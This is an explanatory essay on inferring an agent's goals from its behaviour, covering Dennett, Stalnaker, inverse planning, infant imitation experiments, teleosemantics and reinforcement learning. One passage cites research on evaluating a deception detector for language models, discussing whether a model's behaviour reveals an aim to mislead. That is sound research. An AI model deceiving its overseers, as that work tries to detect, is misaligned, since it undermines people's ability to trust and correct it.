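# Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour: what "working properly" and "planning well" must mean

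## Attributing a goal by asking what the agent would do

Goal attribution means inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. People routinely do this with one another, biologists do it with animals, and AI researchers do it with trained systems whose objectives nobody wrote in by hand. An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings using information about them, such as a person, a mouse, a chess program or a robot. A goal is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, that the agent's actions are aimed at. Agents often fail to achieve their goals, so the outcome an observer sees may not be the one the agent was aiming for.

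Suppose a delivery robot leaves its depot with a crate of flour, turns left at the first junction and stops at a bakery's locked door. The robot may be broken, with steering that sticks to the left when it was bound for a restaurant on the right. It may be misinformed, with a map that wrongly lists the bakery as open. It may be a poor planner, whose route-finding program compares distances but never checks the correct opening hours stored in its memory. Or its goal may have been to stand at that door, perhaps because its owner wants it there when the baker arrives.

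If the goal was to stand at the door, nothing has gone wrong. Under the other three readings, the stop is a failure, and each reading assumes a standard that the robot fell short of. Calling the robot broken assumes that its steering should respond in a certain way. Calling it misinformed assumes that its map should contain certain facts relevant to the trip. Calling it a poor planner assumes that a better plan existed, and a plan can be better only for some goal. The robot's path is the same in all four cases, so an observer cannot infer any of these standards from it.

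### The three conditions and the threat of a circle

A natural way to identify the robot's goal is to ask where it would go if its steering were repaired, its map corrected and a competent route-finder installed. If it would arrive at opening time and unload, its goal was delivery all along. If it would still drive up to the locked door and stay there, its goal was the door. More generally, by this test, an agent has goal G if its actions would tend to bring G about were it working properly, informed in the assumed way and planning well.

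An agent works properly when its parts do what they are supposed to do, by whatever standard defines "supposed to". It is informed in the assumed way when it has the specified information, which might be the whole truth, what it was in a position to learn, or its actual beliefs treated as true. It plans well when it picks actions that suit the goal, given that information. Together these are the ideal conditions, under which an agent's behaviour is meant to show its goal.

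The test may be circular, because applying it may require already knowing the agent's goal. The problem is clearest for planning. Whether waiting at a locked door is a good plan depends on whether the robot came to deliver flour or to be first in the queue, so an observer seems to need to know the goal before judging how well the robot planned. The problem is milder for information, where it arises because the facts an agent needs are the ones relevant to its goal. It also arises for proper functioning if a part works properly exactly when it helps the agent achieve its goal, but there are other standards, such as the function that natural selection gave the part.

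An observer can judge how well an agent plans relative to a goal without assuming which goal the agent has. For each candidate goal, the observer can work out what a well-planned trip would look like, then keep the candidates that match the trip the robot made. Similarly, an observer can say which chess moves would help a player win and which would help the player lose on purpose, without knowing which the player wants. But this works only if the agent's skill is known or assumed. Otherwise, a bad planner with one goal and a good planner with another can make the same trip, and there is a formal proof that behaviour alone cannot distinguish them.

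### Dennett's stances and Stalnaker's dispositions

The test has two main sources in philosophy. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered someone trying to predict a chess computer's next move. From what he called the physical stance, the player would calculate the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the player would follow the program step by step, assuming that every part works as designed. From the intentional stance, the player would work out the best move for a machine with certain goals and information, and predict that move. The design stance needs no expertise when the object is simple. Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers* that almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. If the clock were filled with liquid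 helium, however, only the physical stance would help.

The design stance assumes that the agent functions properly, and the intentional stance adds the other two ideal conditions, that the agent is well informed and chooses well. To infer a goal instead of predicting a move, we use the same reasoning in reverse, from the move to the goal.

Behaviour shows an agent's beliefs only given its desires, and its desires only given its beliefs. Dennett accepted this circularity, writing that it "is no accident". Talking about stored information instead of belief does not help. His example is a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but reads no English, and so does not possess its information in any sense that could guide what he does. The bakery case has the same problem. If the opening hours are in a file that the route-finder never opens, it is not obvious whether the robot has the information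 and plans badly, or lacks it and plans well enough.

Dennett thought the circle had a few fixed points for living things: what a creature needs to survive, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. A delivery robot's behaviour has regularities, but the robot has no survival needs and was not designed by natural selection. Its builders' intentions are the obvious substitute, but relying on them would rule out the possibility at issue, which is that a robot built to deliver flour may end up directed at something else.

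He also described how people respond to a failed prediction. They first suppose that the agent had not heard or seen something, or that it weighs its goals differently, and only later doubt its rationality. Someone who treated the robot this way would favour "it did not know the bakery was shut" or "it was meant to wait there" over "it plans badly", before anyone had examined the route-finder. This bias is reasonable with people, because we rarely have reason to doubt their competence in everyday matters, but it needs a defence when the agent is an unfamiliar machine.

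Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) builds one of the ideal conditions, true beliefs, into the definition of desire. On his account, which *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) quotes as a leading example of its kind, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to produce it if one's beliefs were true. This definition gives the right result for the misinformed robot, which falsely believes that the bakery is open. If that belief were true, the robot's actions would end with flour on the baker's floor, so the locked door is no evidence against the goal of delivery. But a robot whose beliefs are all true would still end up at a locked door if its route-finder ignored half of them. The definition alone gives no reason to say that this robot desired anything other than to end up there, so a separate condition about planning is needed.

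Stalnaker defined belief in a matching way, as a disposition to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini observe, many philosophers who hold this sort of view accept that neither belief nor desire can be specified without the other. We can check whether the whole pattern of an agent's dispositions is that of something acting on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. But a single trip fits more than one combination of belief and desire. The robot's left turn makes sense if its goal is delivery and it believes the bakery is open. It also makes sense if its goal is to wait and it believes the bakery is shut.

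Stalnaker's theory also has what Stanley, in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, calls a backward-looking side. A belief is a state that, under optimal conditions, an agent is in only if the thing believed is so, and because it is so, much as tree rings under the right conditions indicate a tree's age. This ties belief to its causes in the world as well as to desire, which would break the circle at one point. But the theory must then specify the optimal conditions. Stanley cites Barry Loewer's requirement that all theories of this type do so without mentioning beliefs, meanings or anything else of the kind they are supposed to explain. The three-condition test must meet the same requirement, with "goal" added to the list, if it is to define goals and not merely help in guessing them.

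The argument for a proper-functioning condition comes from counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) notes that if a desire were simply a disposition to bring something about, a person who tends to stutter would desire to stutter. Philosophers usually respond by defining a desire for an outcome as a readiness to do whatever one believes will produce it. Dennis Stampe found a counterexample to this definition too. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and the thought itself makes her serve that way. She does what she believes will produce a double fault, but she doesn't want one. The natural conclusion is that her nerves are interfering with her serve, which is a judgment about how she is supposed to work. Some theorists therefore define desires as states whose function is to produce action, whether or not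 they actually produce it.

An observer can also misjudge an agent by stating its goal too coarsely. Grant and Phillips-Brown's *Getting what you want* describes Millie, who is eating a biscuit and says truly that she wants to drink some milk. The only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she is not disposed to drink it. Her goal is more specific than "drink milk", so an observer who took those words as a full statement of it would wrongly count her as broken or as a bad planner for leaving the carton alone. Likewise, a robot that declines to ram the bakery door may be pursuing its goal perfectly well, because "deliver the flour" does not spell out most of the unwanted ways of delivering it.

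### Policy, reward function and planner

Formal work on goal inference uses three terms to keep these matters apart. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation, including situations it never meets. For the robot, it would be a table with an entry for every combination of junction, hour and door state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each situation or action a number according to how good it is for the agent. The robot might get ten points for flour inside the bakery and lose one for every minute on the road. A planner is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, with all its skill, limits and biases. An observer sees at most some entries of the policy, and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from them.

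In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compares two noughts-and-crosses players that play identically. One searches ahead for the move that leaves it best placed against the opponent's best replies, and the other looks up each move in a giant table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the player that searches still plays perfectly, but the one with the table loses to almost anybody. Their policies match in every situation in the original game but differ once games under other rules are included. Attributing the goal of winning to a player means predicting that it would play to win in those other games too, which is true only of the player that searches. The test therefore has to consider what an agent would do, not only what it has done.

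### What makes it true, and how an observer finds out

Asking what an agent would do can explain what makes it true that the agent has a goal, or show how an observer could find out. David Lewis made this distinction in a 1974 essay on interpretation. He imagined working out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl from the physical facts, but his question was "how do the facts determine these facts?" rather than how anyone could discover them.

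On Stalnaker's view, an agent's dispositions determine its goals. On Dennett's, it is enough that treating the agent as rational, with those goals, predicts its behaviour well. Dennett himself raised the objection that we can "predict" a lectern in the same way, by treating it as a rational thing that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He replied that this gives us no prediction we did not already have, because we chose the beliefs and desires to fit. If one trip is our only evidence about the robot at the locked door, attributing to it the goal of standing there has much the same problem. The goal fits the trip perfectly but has not yet predicted anything.

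Writers on AI still disagree about what follows when it is useful to treat a system as an agent. *Can AI systems have free will?* holds that, if one takes Dennett's criterion seriously, this usefulness is good evidence that AI systems really are agents with beliefs and desires.

According to the same 2026 paper, an account of only their low-level algorithms would leave out what they can do as thinkers and agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system really is. Different texts by Dennett support these two readings. In 1971 he defined intentional systems by the success of the strategy and explicitly did not claim that they really have beliefs and desires. By 1981 he held that anything whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense, and that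 the strategy's success is an objective matter even though the choice to use it is free. He also allowed that two rival interpretations of the same person might work about equally well, with no further fact to decide between them.

Past success also doesn't guarantee that the predictions will keep holding. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) defends Dennett's view as an account of what people mean by agency. Shah replied that the view gives no reason to expect an AI system to stay predictable in circumstances unlike any that people have observed. jbkjr agreed that this expectation needs further assumptions about how the system works inside, but still defended the stance as an account of the concept of agency.

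Even if there is a definite fact about what an agent's goal is, an observer may be unable to tell from its behaviour. Clarke, in *Goal Ascription for the A-rational*, describes Bob, who reaches into a tin and grasps some biscuits. He may have wanted the biscuits, or whatever was in the tin, or his hand may have closed on them by accident, and his movements and the obstacles around him don't show which. An observer can learn more by changing the circumstances. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly does not believe it, the second, simpler explanation becomes more likely. Researchers can run many variations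 like this on a language model by altering its prompt, but Smith and colleagues found that a new prompt sometimes seems to change what the model believes, and then a change in its behaviour is no clear evidence about its goal.

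## Inferring goals by assuming efficient action

The simplest version of the test assumes that all three ideal conditions hold: every part of the agent works, the agent knows its surroundings as they are, and it takes the most efficient available route to its goal, measured by distance, time or effort. An observer who accepts this can learn a lot from a path, because any one path would be inefficient for most destinations. If the delivery robot drives along two sides of a square when it could have cut across to the bakery, it was probably going somewhere else, or somewhere else first.

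Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *‘Obsessed with goals’*, describe goal inference as an inverse problem, in which the observer works back from an effect to its cause but too many causes could have produced that effect. Vision has the same difficulty, since infinitely many arrangements of solid objects would cast the same image on the retina. The visual system relies on assumptions, such as that light comes from above, which is nearly always true outdoors but can mislead under artificial light. Observers inferring goals likewise assume that the agent acts efficiently, and this gives the right answer only when the agent's behaviour is nearly efficient. Csibra and Gergely expect living things to act efficiently because organisms tend to conserve energy, a reason that doesn't apply to a delivery robot with a poor route-finder.

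### Infants and the jumping circle

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) tested whether infants already assume that agents act efficiently. The study used habituation, in which experimenters repeat an event until an infant loses interest and then time how long the infant looks at something new. A longer look suggests surprise. One group of infants watched a small circle reach another object by jumping over an obstacle. A comparison group watched the same jump with no obstacle in the way. Both groups then saw two test events in which nothing blocked the route. The circle made the same jump in one and went straight across in the other.

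The infants who had seen the circle clear an obstacle looked longer at the old jump, even though it was familiar. The comparison group looked equally long at both events, so a general liking for jumps can't explain the result. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) reports that 9-month-olds respond in the same way as 12-month-olds. A further study removed the cues that might make a shape look alive, such as moving by itself, and the effect remained.

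Adults who watch the film tend to say that the circle wants to reach the other one and thinks the obstacle is solid. Csibra and Gergely argue that an infant can interpret the action without attributing either the desire or the belief to the circle. The infant has to relate three facts about the world as it sees it: the action, the end state, and the physical constraints, here the obstacle. The end state explains the action if the action is the most sensible way to reach it given the constraints. Csibra and Gergely call this way of interpreting behaviour the teleological stance. "To get to the other side" is a teleological answer to why the chicken crossed the road, whereas "it wanted to be on the other side" adds a mental state that existed before the chicken moved.

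The stance works as long as the agent's beliefs are true, because the observer's own view of the scene can then stand in for the agent's. It fails when someone acts on a false belief or is pretending. To make sense of those cases, a child has to imagine a situation that isn't real and attribute it to the agent. Csibra and Gergely think this is how talk of beliefs and desires begins. They concede that their experiments can't rule out that infants attribute desires. As a test, they proposed showing the films to children with autism, who have trouble with tasks that require attributing mental states. If these children responded as the infants did, the teleological stance would not depend on a theory of other minds. Nobody had run that study when they wrote.

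### Pressing a lamp with the forehead

In 2002 Gergely's group tested whether infants make the same assumption when they imitate. Infants aged 14 months watched an adult lean forward and light a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some saw her with a blanket hanging loosely round her shoulders and her hands resting on the table, while others saw her holding the blanket closed with both hands. *Beyond rational imitation*, by Király, Csibra and Gergely, reviews the experiment and reports that 69% of the infants who had seen her with free hands touched the lamp with their own heads when they were later given the chance, compared with 21% of those who had seen her with her hands full. The group's explanation was that an adult with full hands has a good reason to use her head, which doesn't apply to an infant whose hands are free, whereas an adult with free hands must have some other reason,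 which may apply to the infant too.

The motor-resonance account is a rival explanation that needs no judgment about efficiency. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, describe it in order to criticise it. On this account, seeing an action activates the observer's own motor programme for it, if the observer has one. Infants can't bend down to the lamp without putting their hands beside it, so they can do what an adult does with her hands on the table, but not what she does while clutching a blanket.

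*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017) describes how Markus Paulus and colleagues tested this account with new versions of the task. In one, the adult's hands hung free under a blanket held shut by a large button. In another she raised both hands, and in a third she rested them on the table with a ball in each. The infants imitated most when her hands were on the table, whether or not they held balls. If infants assumed efficient action, they should have imitated less when she held the balls, which gave her a reason not to use her hands, and more when she raised her hands, which were free.

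Buttelmann and Zmyj object that hands under a blanket may look occupied to an infant, who may not understand what a button does. The point about the button is fair, but it doesn't apply to raised hands, which the infants could see. Beisert and colleagues offered another explanation in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012): the sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket distracts infants from what she does with her head. They repeated the original result, with 10 of 14 infants imitating when her hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. But when infants could get used to the sight first, 11 of 15 imitated an adult whose hands were occupied.

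Infants may also be unable to do the reasoning. Paulus (2012), in *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?*, argues that they would have to judge what another person can do, reason about their own bodies, and think about what the person could have done instead. In an earlier experiment of his, two-and-a-half-year-olds had difficulty choosing the right helper, for example a tall person rather than a short one to fetch something from a high cupboard. The jumping circle requires less reasoning, because infants only have to compare two routes through a space they can see.

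Király and colleagues replied with an experiment on 69 infants of 14 months. In half of the conditions, the adult called the infant by name and made eye contact before lighting the lamp. In the other half, she made the same movements without looking at the infant, who was playing with a parent about two metres away. Infants imitated her more when her hands were free than when they were full, but only if she had addressed them. Motor resonance and distraction should have had the same effect in both settings, since the movements and the blanket were the same. The copying was also inexact, as only three of the 28 infants who used their heads touched the lamp with the forehead as the adult had. The rest used a mouth, nose or cheek, or just leaned close. Every infant in the experiment tried the lamp by hand first.

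In their reply, Király and colleagues concede that the 2002 explanation made the appeal to rationality practically unfalsifiable, because both copying and not copying counted as evidence for it. They now propose that an adult who addresses an infant signals that there is something to learn, and that the infant then stops requiring the action to be efficient and stores "touch it with your head" as a subgoal of lighting the lamp. The forehead experiments are therefore weaker evidence that infants expect efficiency than the jumping circle is. But they do suggest that when an action is plainly inefficient, an observer may treat the inefficient part as part of the goal.

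### Inverse planning step by step

Under a strict rule of efficiency, an observer can't infer the goal of an agent that takes even one step out of its way, because the most efficient route to any goal would not include that step. In inverse planning, the observer instead estimates, for each candidate goal, how likely a planner with that goal would be to produce the observed actions. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) presents a version with three components.

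The observer starts with a prior, which is a probability for each goal before the agent has moved. Next comes the probability of each action given a goal. Baker and colleagues assume that better actions are more probable but not certain, an assumption known as noisy rationality:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × Q)

Q is the value of the action for that goal. In a maze, it is minus the total cost of taking the action and then travelling to the goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer divides by the sum over all available actions to make the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. When β is very large, the agent almost always takes the lowest-cost route, and when β is 0, it moves at random. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) note in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* that this rule is also called a Boltzmann policy.

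Finally, Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose the delivery robot stands in the middle of a long street, with a bakery (goal A) at the left end and a restaurant (goal B) at the right end, and the observer thinks the two goals are equally likely. Each step costs 1 unit. If the robot is going to the bakery, a step to the right makes the total cost 2 units higher than a step to the left would, because the robot has to step back again. If it is going to the restaurant, a step to the left makes the total cost 2 units higher.

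The robot steps left. With β = 1, a robot bound for the bakery would do this with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, and one bound for the restaurant with probability 0.12. As the priors are equal, the probability of goal A, the bakery, is now 0.88. When the robot steps left again, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the two steps under each goal, which gives 0.776 for the bakery and 0.014 for the restaurant. The probability of A rises to 0.98.

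With β = 0.1, the robot is only slightly more likely to step the right way than the wrong way, so the same two steps raise the probability of A only to 0.55 and then 0.60. With β = −1, which describes a planner that reliably prefers the worse action, a single step to the left lowers the probability of A to 0.12, and the restaurant becomes the better guess. The observer draws different conclusions from the same behaviour because the assumption about how well the robot plans has changed.

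### How closely the method matches human judgment

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared calculations of this kind with adults' judgments. Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze and were asked to think of it as an intelligent alien with a goal. In the simplest model, the dot had one fixed goal. In a richer one, the goal could change along the way, with a set probability at each step, and in another, the dot could have a single subgoal before its final goal. For comparison, Baker and colleagues included a rule of thumb based only on the dot's last move, in which the goal is taken to be the object the dot moved towards.

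In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 short films of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals and a wall. Each film paused before the dot reached a goal, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings depended on routes that the dot had not taken. When the dot went round a wall that had a gap, they rated goal B as less likely than when the wall was solid, since a dot heading for B could have gone straight through the gap. The second experiment used 95 films and 16 participants, who saw a longer path and judged which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier point.

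In the third experiment, 23 people saw up to four complete paths to a single visible goal and then rated which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting place. In conditions where every path went through the same unmarked square, participants came to expect a detour through that square, and expected it more strongly with each new path and when the detour was longer.

The correlations between each model and the average human ratings were:

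| Model | Goal so far | Goal at an earlier point | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb does nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment. Most films had an obvious answer, and the two differ mainly on a few where the last move was ambiguous but the whole path was not. The gap is much wider in the third experiment. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route, while the changing-goal model treated each detour as a change of goal and then predicted more of them.

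These correlations are high, but they measure how well a model agrees with people, who may be wrong. The dots had no goals except the ones the experimenters drew paths for. The participants also knew from the instructions that they were watching agents with goals, which is often what is in doubt. No single model of goals was best in all three experiments.

Baker and colleagues chose β after collecting the ratings, to fit them. For the changing-goal model, the best value was 2.0 in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second, although the paths came from the same set. One reason they suggest is that the instructions for the second experiment included a sentence saying that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go. If that is right, this one sentence led people to assume a less reliable planner.

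The best β also depended on which goals a model allowed. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best with a β of 0.5, because it could account for a detour only as noise. The subgoal model could account for the same detour as a visit to a subgoal, and fitted best at 2.5. The dots' movements are therefore consistent with both careless planning towards simple goals and fairly careful planning towards complicated ones.

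### Repeated errors

A complicated enough goal will fit any path exactly, since the observer can add a subgoal at every turn. A Bayesian observer avoids this by giving complicated goals a low prior, so that they need strong evidence. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone walking home from work. An occasional small detour is probably chance, but if she regularly goes a few blocks out of her way at the same spot, she is probably stopping for groceries.

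An observer who assumes efficient action can mistake a recurring error for a goal. Suppose the robot's map wrongly marks a street as closed, so that it passes the same corner on every trip to the bakery. The detour's utility is 4 units lower than the direct route's if the goal is simply the bakery, and 4 units higher if the goal is to reach the bakery by way of that corner. The observer initially considers the simple goal a thousand times more probable. With β = 1, each trip multiplies the odds in favour of the corner goal by e⁴, or about 55. After one trip the simple goal is still ahead by about 18 to 1, but after two the corner goal leads by about 3 to 1. After three it leads by more than 160 to 1, and the observer is almost certain that the robot wants to pass the corner, when it does so only because of the mistake in its map.

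More observation makes this worse, because noisy rationality assumes that errors are independent. A robot that slips at random should leave its route in different places, so if it makes the same slip three times in a row, a preference for the corner seems a better explanation than chance. But sticking steering or a flaw in the route-finder would also make the robot repeat the slip. An observer using this method would likewise conclude that someone who habitually leaves too late for the train values the last few minutes at home.

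People sometimes recognise that an action was a mistake, and even 18-month-olds copy what an adult meant to do rather than what the adult did by accident. Inverse planning can do the same only if the observer supplies a model of a planner that makes that particular mistake.

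## What it means for the agent to be working properly

If a delivery robot's steering pulls to the left, its left turns are poor evidence of where it is trying to go. But the pull is a fault only if the steering is supposed to do something else. Philosophers of biology call what a part is supposed to do its function, and a part can have a function it cannot perform. For example, a damaged pineal gland that no longer secretes melatonin still has the function of secreting it. The main candidates for what determines a part's function are a history of selection, a designer's intention, and the part's role in how the system maintains itself.

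### Selection, design and self-maintenance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes Karen Neander's definition, on which a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind those parts. Ruth Millikan's theory is similar but also covers things that people copy from one another. Some versions count only recent selection, so a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying, even though they evolved from wings. Fred Dretske and David Papineau allow functions that come from learning within a single life.

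On these theories, an agent malfunctions when one of its parts fails to do what earlier parts of that type were selected for doing. An agent with an unusual goal can have parts that all work properly. For example, a woman who decides to count every tree in her city may see, walk and remember as well as anyone, so she isn't malfunctioning when she spends hours in the park.

It is harder to say what working properly means for the parts that produce motives. Papineau holds that a desire is for whatever effect led selection to favour it. His critics point out that a person can want to die, or to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia tree, and that no selection process favoured either desire because of the effect it aims at. Papineau could answer that people form new desires by recombining concepts that got their content from older desires, but this answer still needs to be worked out in detail.

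An artefact's function can come from its designer's intention. A trackpad is for moving the cursor because someone designed it to do that, and the robot's steering is faulty if its builders meant it to respond to commands in both directions. This approach separates faults from goals well as long as the intention for a part doesn't specify a destination. Steering should respond the same way whether the robot is going to the bakery or the restaurant. But if the builders' intention for the whole robot counts too, any goal other than delivery is a defect. Designers' intentions also can't explain what it is to have a goal, because intending something already involves having a goal.

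Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* defends an organisational account, on which functions come from how a living system currently maintains itself. The heart's function is to pump blood at a certain rate because the liver, lungs and veins depend on its doing so, and the heart depends on them in turn. The paper extends this account to behaviour. An animal's habits also support one another, and an action's success or failure can affect the whole network of habits.

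Barandiaran and Rama look at the whole course of an action to judge an agent's goal. They reject the idea that the goal is whatever state the agent ends up in, because then no agent could ever fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. An agent with a goal makes up for disturbances and tries another route when something blocks it. If it succeeds, it moves on to something else. If it fails, it adjusts its method, tries a different one, or gives up in a way that affects what it does next. A broken washing machine that keeps running the same programme does none of this.

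On this account, an error is a breakdown in coordination among the agent's own activities, as in the A-not-B error, which infants make between about 8 and 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B in full view, and after a delay of a few seconds the infant reaches for A. The reach is more likely a habit that conflicts with the goal of finding the toy than a sign that the infant wants to search at A. Infants do significantly better if they stand rather than sit for the B trials, and a new posture is unlikely to give them a new goal. They also don't reliably make the error when they only have to look.

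### The frog and the kimu

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, so it will snap at a dark pellet that someone rolls past it. The frog could be seeking flies, food, or small dark moving things. If it is seeking food, snapping at the pellet is a mistake, but if it is seeking small dark moving things, it got what it was after. Philosophers have mostly argued about what the frog's visual signal represents, but each answer suggests a matching answer about what the snap is for.

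Millikan starts with the part of the frog that uses the signal. The frog's prey-catching system spread because it provided food, which it could do only when the signal coincided with food. She concludes that the signal means food, so the frog is wrong about the pellet. Neander looks instead at the part that produces the signal. Frogs' eyes have never been able to detect nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured them for responding to it. She therefore takes the signal to mean something small, dark and moving. On her account, a healthy frog is right about the pellet, while a brain-damaged frog that tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs is wrong.

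Jerry Fodor objected that the history of selection can't decide whether the frog's snapping is for catching flies or for catching small dark moving things. Suppose that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. Snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things would then have helped the frog's ancestors equally. Millikan and Neander can each give a definite answer, but only by picking different links in the chain of effects from spotting the fly to digesting it, and every link helped the frog's ancestors.

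Nobody designed the frog, so the design account doesn't apply. On the organisational account, a frog that became choosier or moved to another spot after swallowing several pellets was probably after food. If it instead kept snapping at pellets until it starved, it would be behaving more like the washing machine, and we would have less reason to attribute any goal to it.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how what selection favoured can differ from what a creature seeks. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. Those with the mutation enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps these kimu out of their way. On Millikan's theory the brain state represents a place free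 of snorf, and she accepts this result. Yet if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, these kimu would eagerly walk up to it.

Carolyn Price defends Millikan's reading by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing red. Avoiding predators does better explain why the habit spread, but Millikan's reading gives the wrong prediction about the flag. A kimu can walk into the crowd with every part of it working properly. Neander's theory looks at what the visual system responds to, and its answer, that the kimu detect red, is more useful here.

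### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles produces an exact physical replica of him, called Swampman. Davidson's friends can't tell the two apart, but Swampman has no ancestors, no designer and no past learning. If functions come from history, his heart isn't for pumping blood, a limp wouldn't be a malfunction, and it makes no sense to ask what he would do if he were working properly. On the organisational account, his heart has its function as soon as the rest of his body depends on it.

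Neander defends the historical theories by arguing that we infer functions from intricate structure because in nature such structure always has a history, and that this habit misleads us about an invented case like Swampman. She and Millikan also compare goals and thoughts to water. People in 1700 could easily have imagined water that wasn't H2O, but such water is impossible. Papineau replies that the theory describes the actual world, so a merely possible creature can't refute it. These replies may save the theory, but they don't help an observer, who would predict Swampman's behaviour very well by attributing Davidson's goals to him.

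In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Abram Demski takes the observer's side. He had argued in *Teleosemantics!* that a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect, and that meaning is one kind of purpose. James Diacoumis objected that nothing had optimised Swampman's thoughts. Demski answered by distinguishing two senses of "optimised". A thing is "historically-optimized" if some process, such as evolution or a designer, shaped it for a purpose. It is "structurally-optimized" if supposing that it serves a purpose predicts its features well, whatever its origin. A chess grandmaster's moves make sense as attempts to win, and ordinary biological purposes would likewise predict a great deal about Swampman.

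Demski admits that, on this view, if drifting gas somewhere in the universe momentarily forms the pattern "1+1=2", as it will, the pattern means something. Anyone who finds that absurd can require a history for meaning and deny that Swampman's thoughts mean anything, at least until his brain has had time to improve them by observing the world. Demski regards the choice as open. One commenter suggested that Swampman's thoughts could have meaning even if the gas pattern has none, because Swampman has mechanisms that produce and use his thoughts, while nothing in the gas produces or uses the pattern.

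Theories that don't appeal to history face another objection. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes Bence Nanay's proposal that a part's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. Thick fur would then have the function of keeping an animal warm in winter but lose that function in a hot summer. *The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics* argues that such theories make what a state represents depend either too much on present circumstances or, in the end, on history.

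Structural optimisation gives an observer a way to recognise a malfunction. If delivering flour explains the robot's cargo bay, map and brakes, a wheel that always pulls left is probably a fault. But this reasoning is circular again, because the observer uses a guess about the goal to decide which parts are working.

### Whether training gives a network functions and goals

A neural network has a history of training rather than evolution. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts step by step to reduce a measure of error called the loss. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) says the Swampman case raises the question of whether an AI system's internal states need the right history to represent anything, or whether learning, design and their role in the system can be enough. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of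 artificial selection, so the function of a set of weights is the part it plays in reducing the loss.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, agrees that learning can give functions to features of a system, but argues that only some kinds of learning give a whole system goals. He starts from Dretske's theory of action. A bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck in that state because the pellets taste good. For Dretske, this is enough to make the pecking an action. But AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, meets the same conditions. Pictures of pandas produce a certain pattern of activity inside it, and it has learned to answer "panda" when that pattern occurs. Butlin thinks AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but no goal.

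AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the trainer supplies the right answer for each input and the network's answers don't affect what it sees next. In reinforcement learning, a system receives only a numerical reward, and its actions help determine its next situation. It can therefore learn to do something now because of what that makes possible later. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, it moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

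R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ (gamma) makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the delivery robot is at a junction. Turning left earns 1 point and ends the trip. Turning right earns nothing but leads to a yard where unloading earns 10. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the robot corrects each estimate by the full error. On its first trip to the yard, it learns that unloading is worth 10. On the second, the error for turning right is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The robot now rates turning right at 9 and turning left at no more than 1, so it prefers to turn right even though that turn earns nothing itself.

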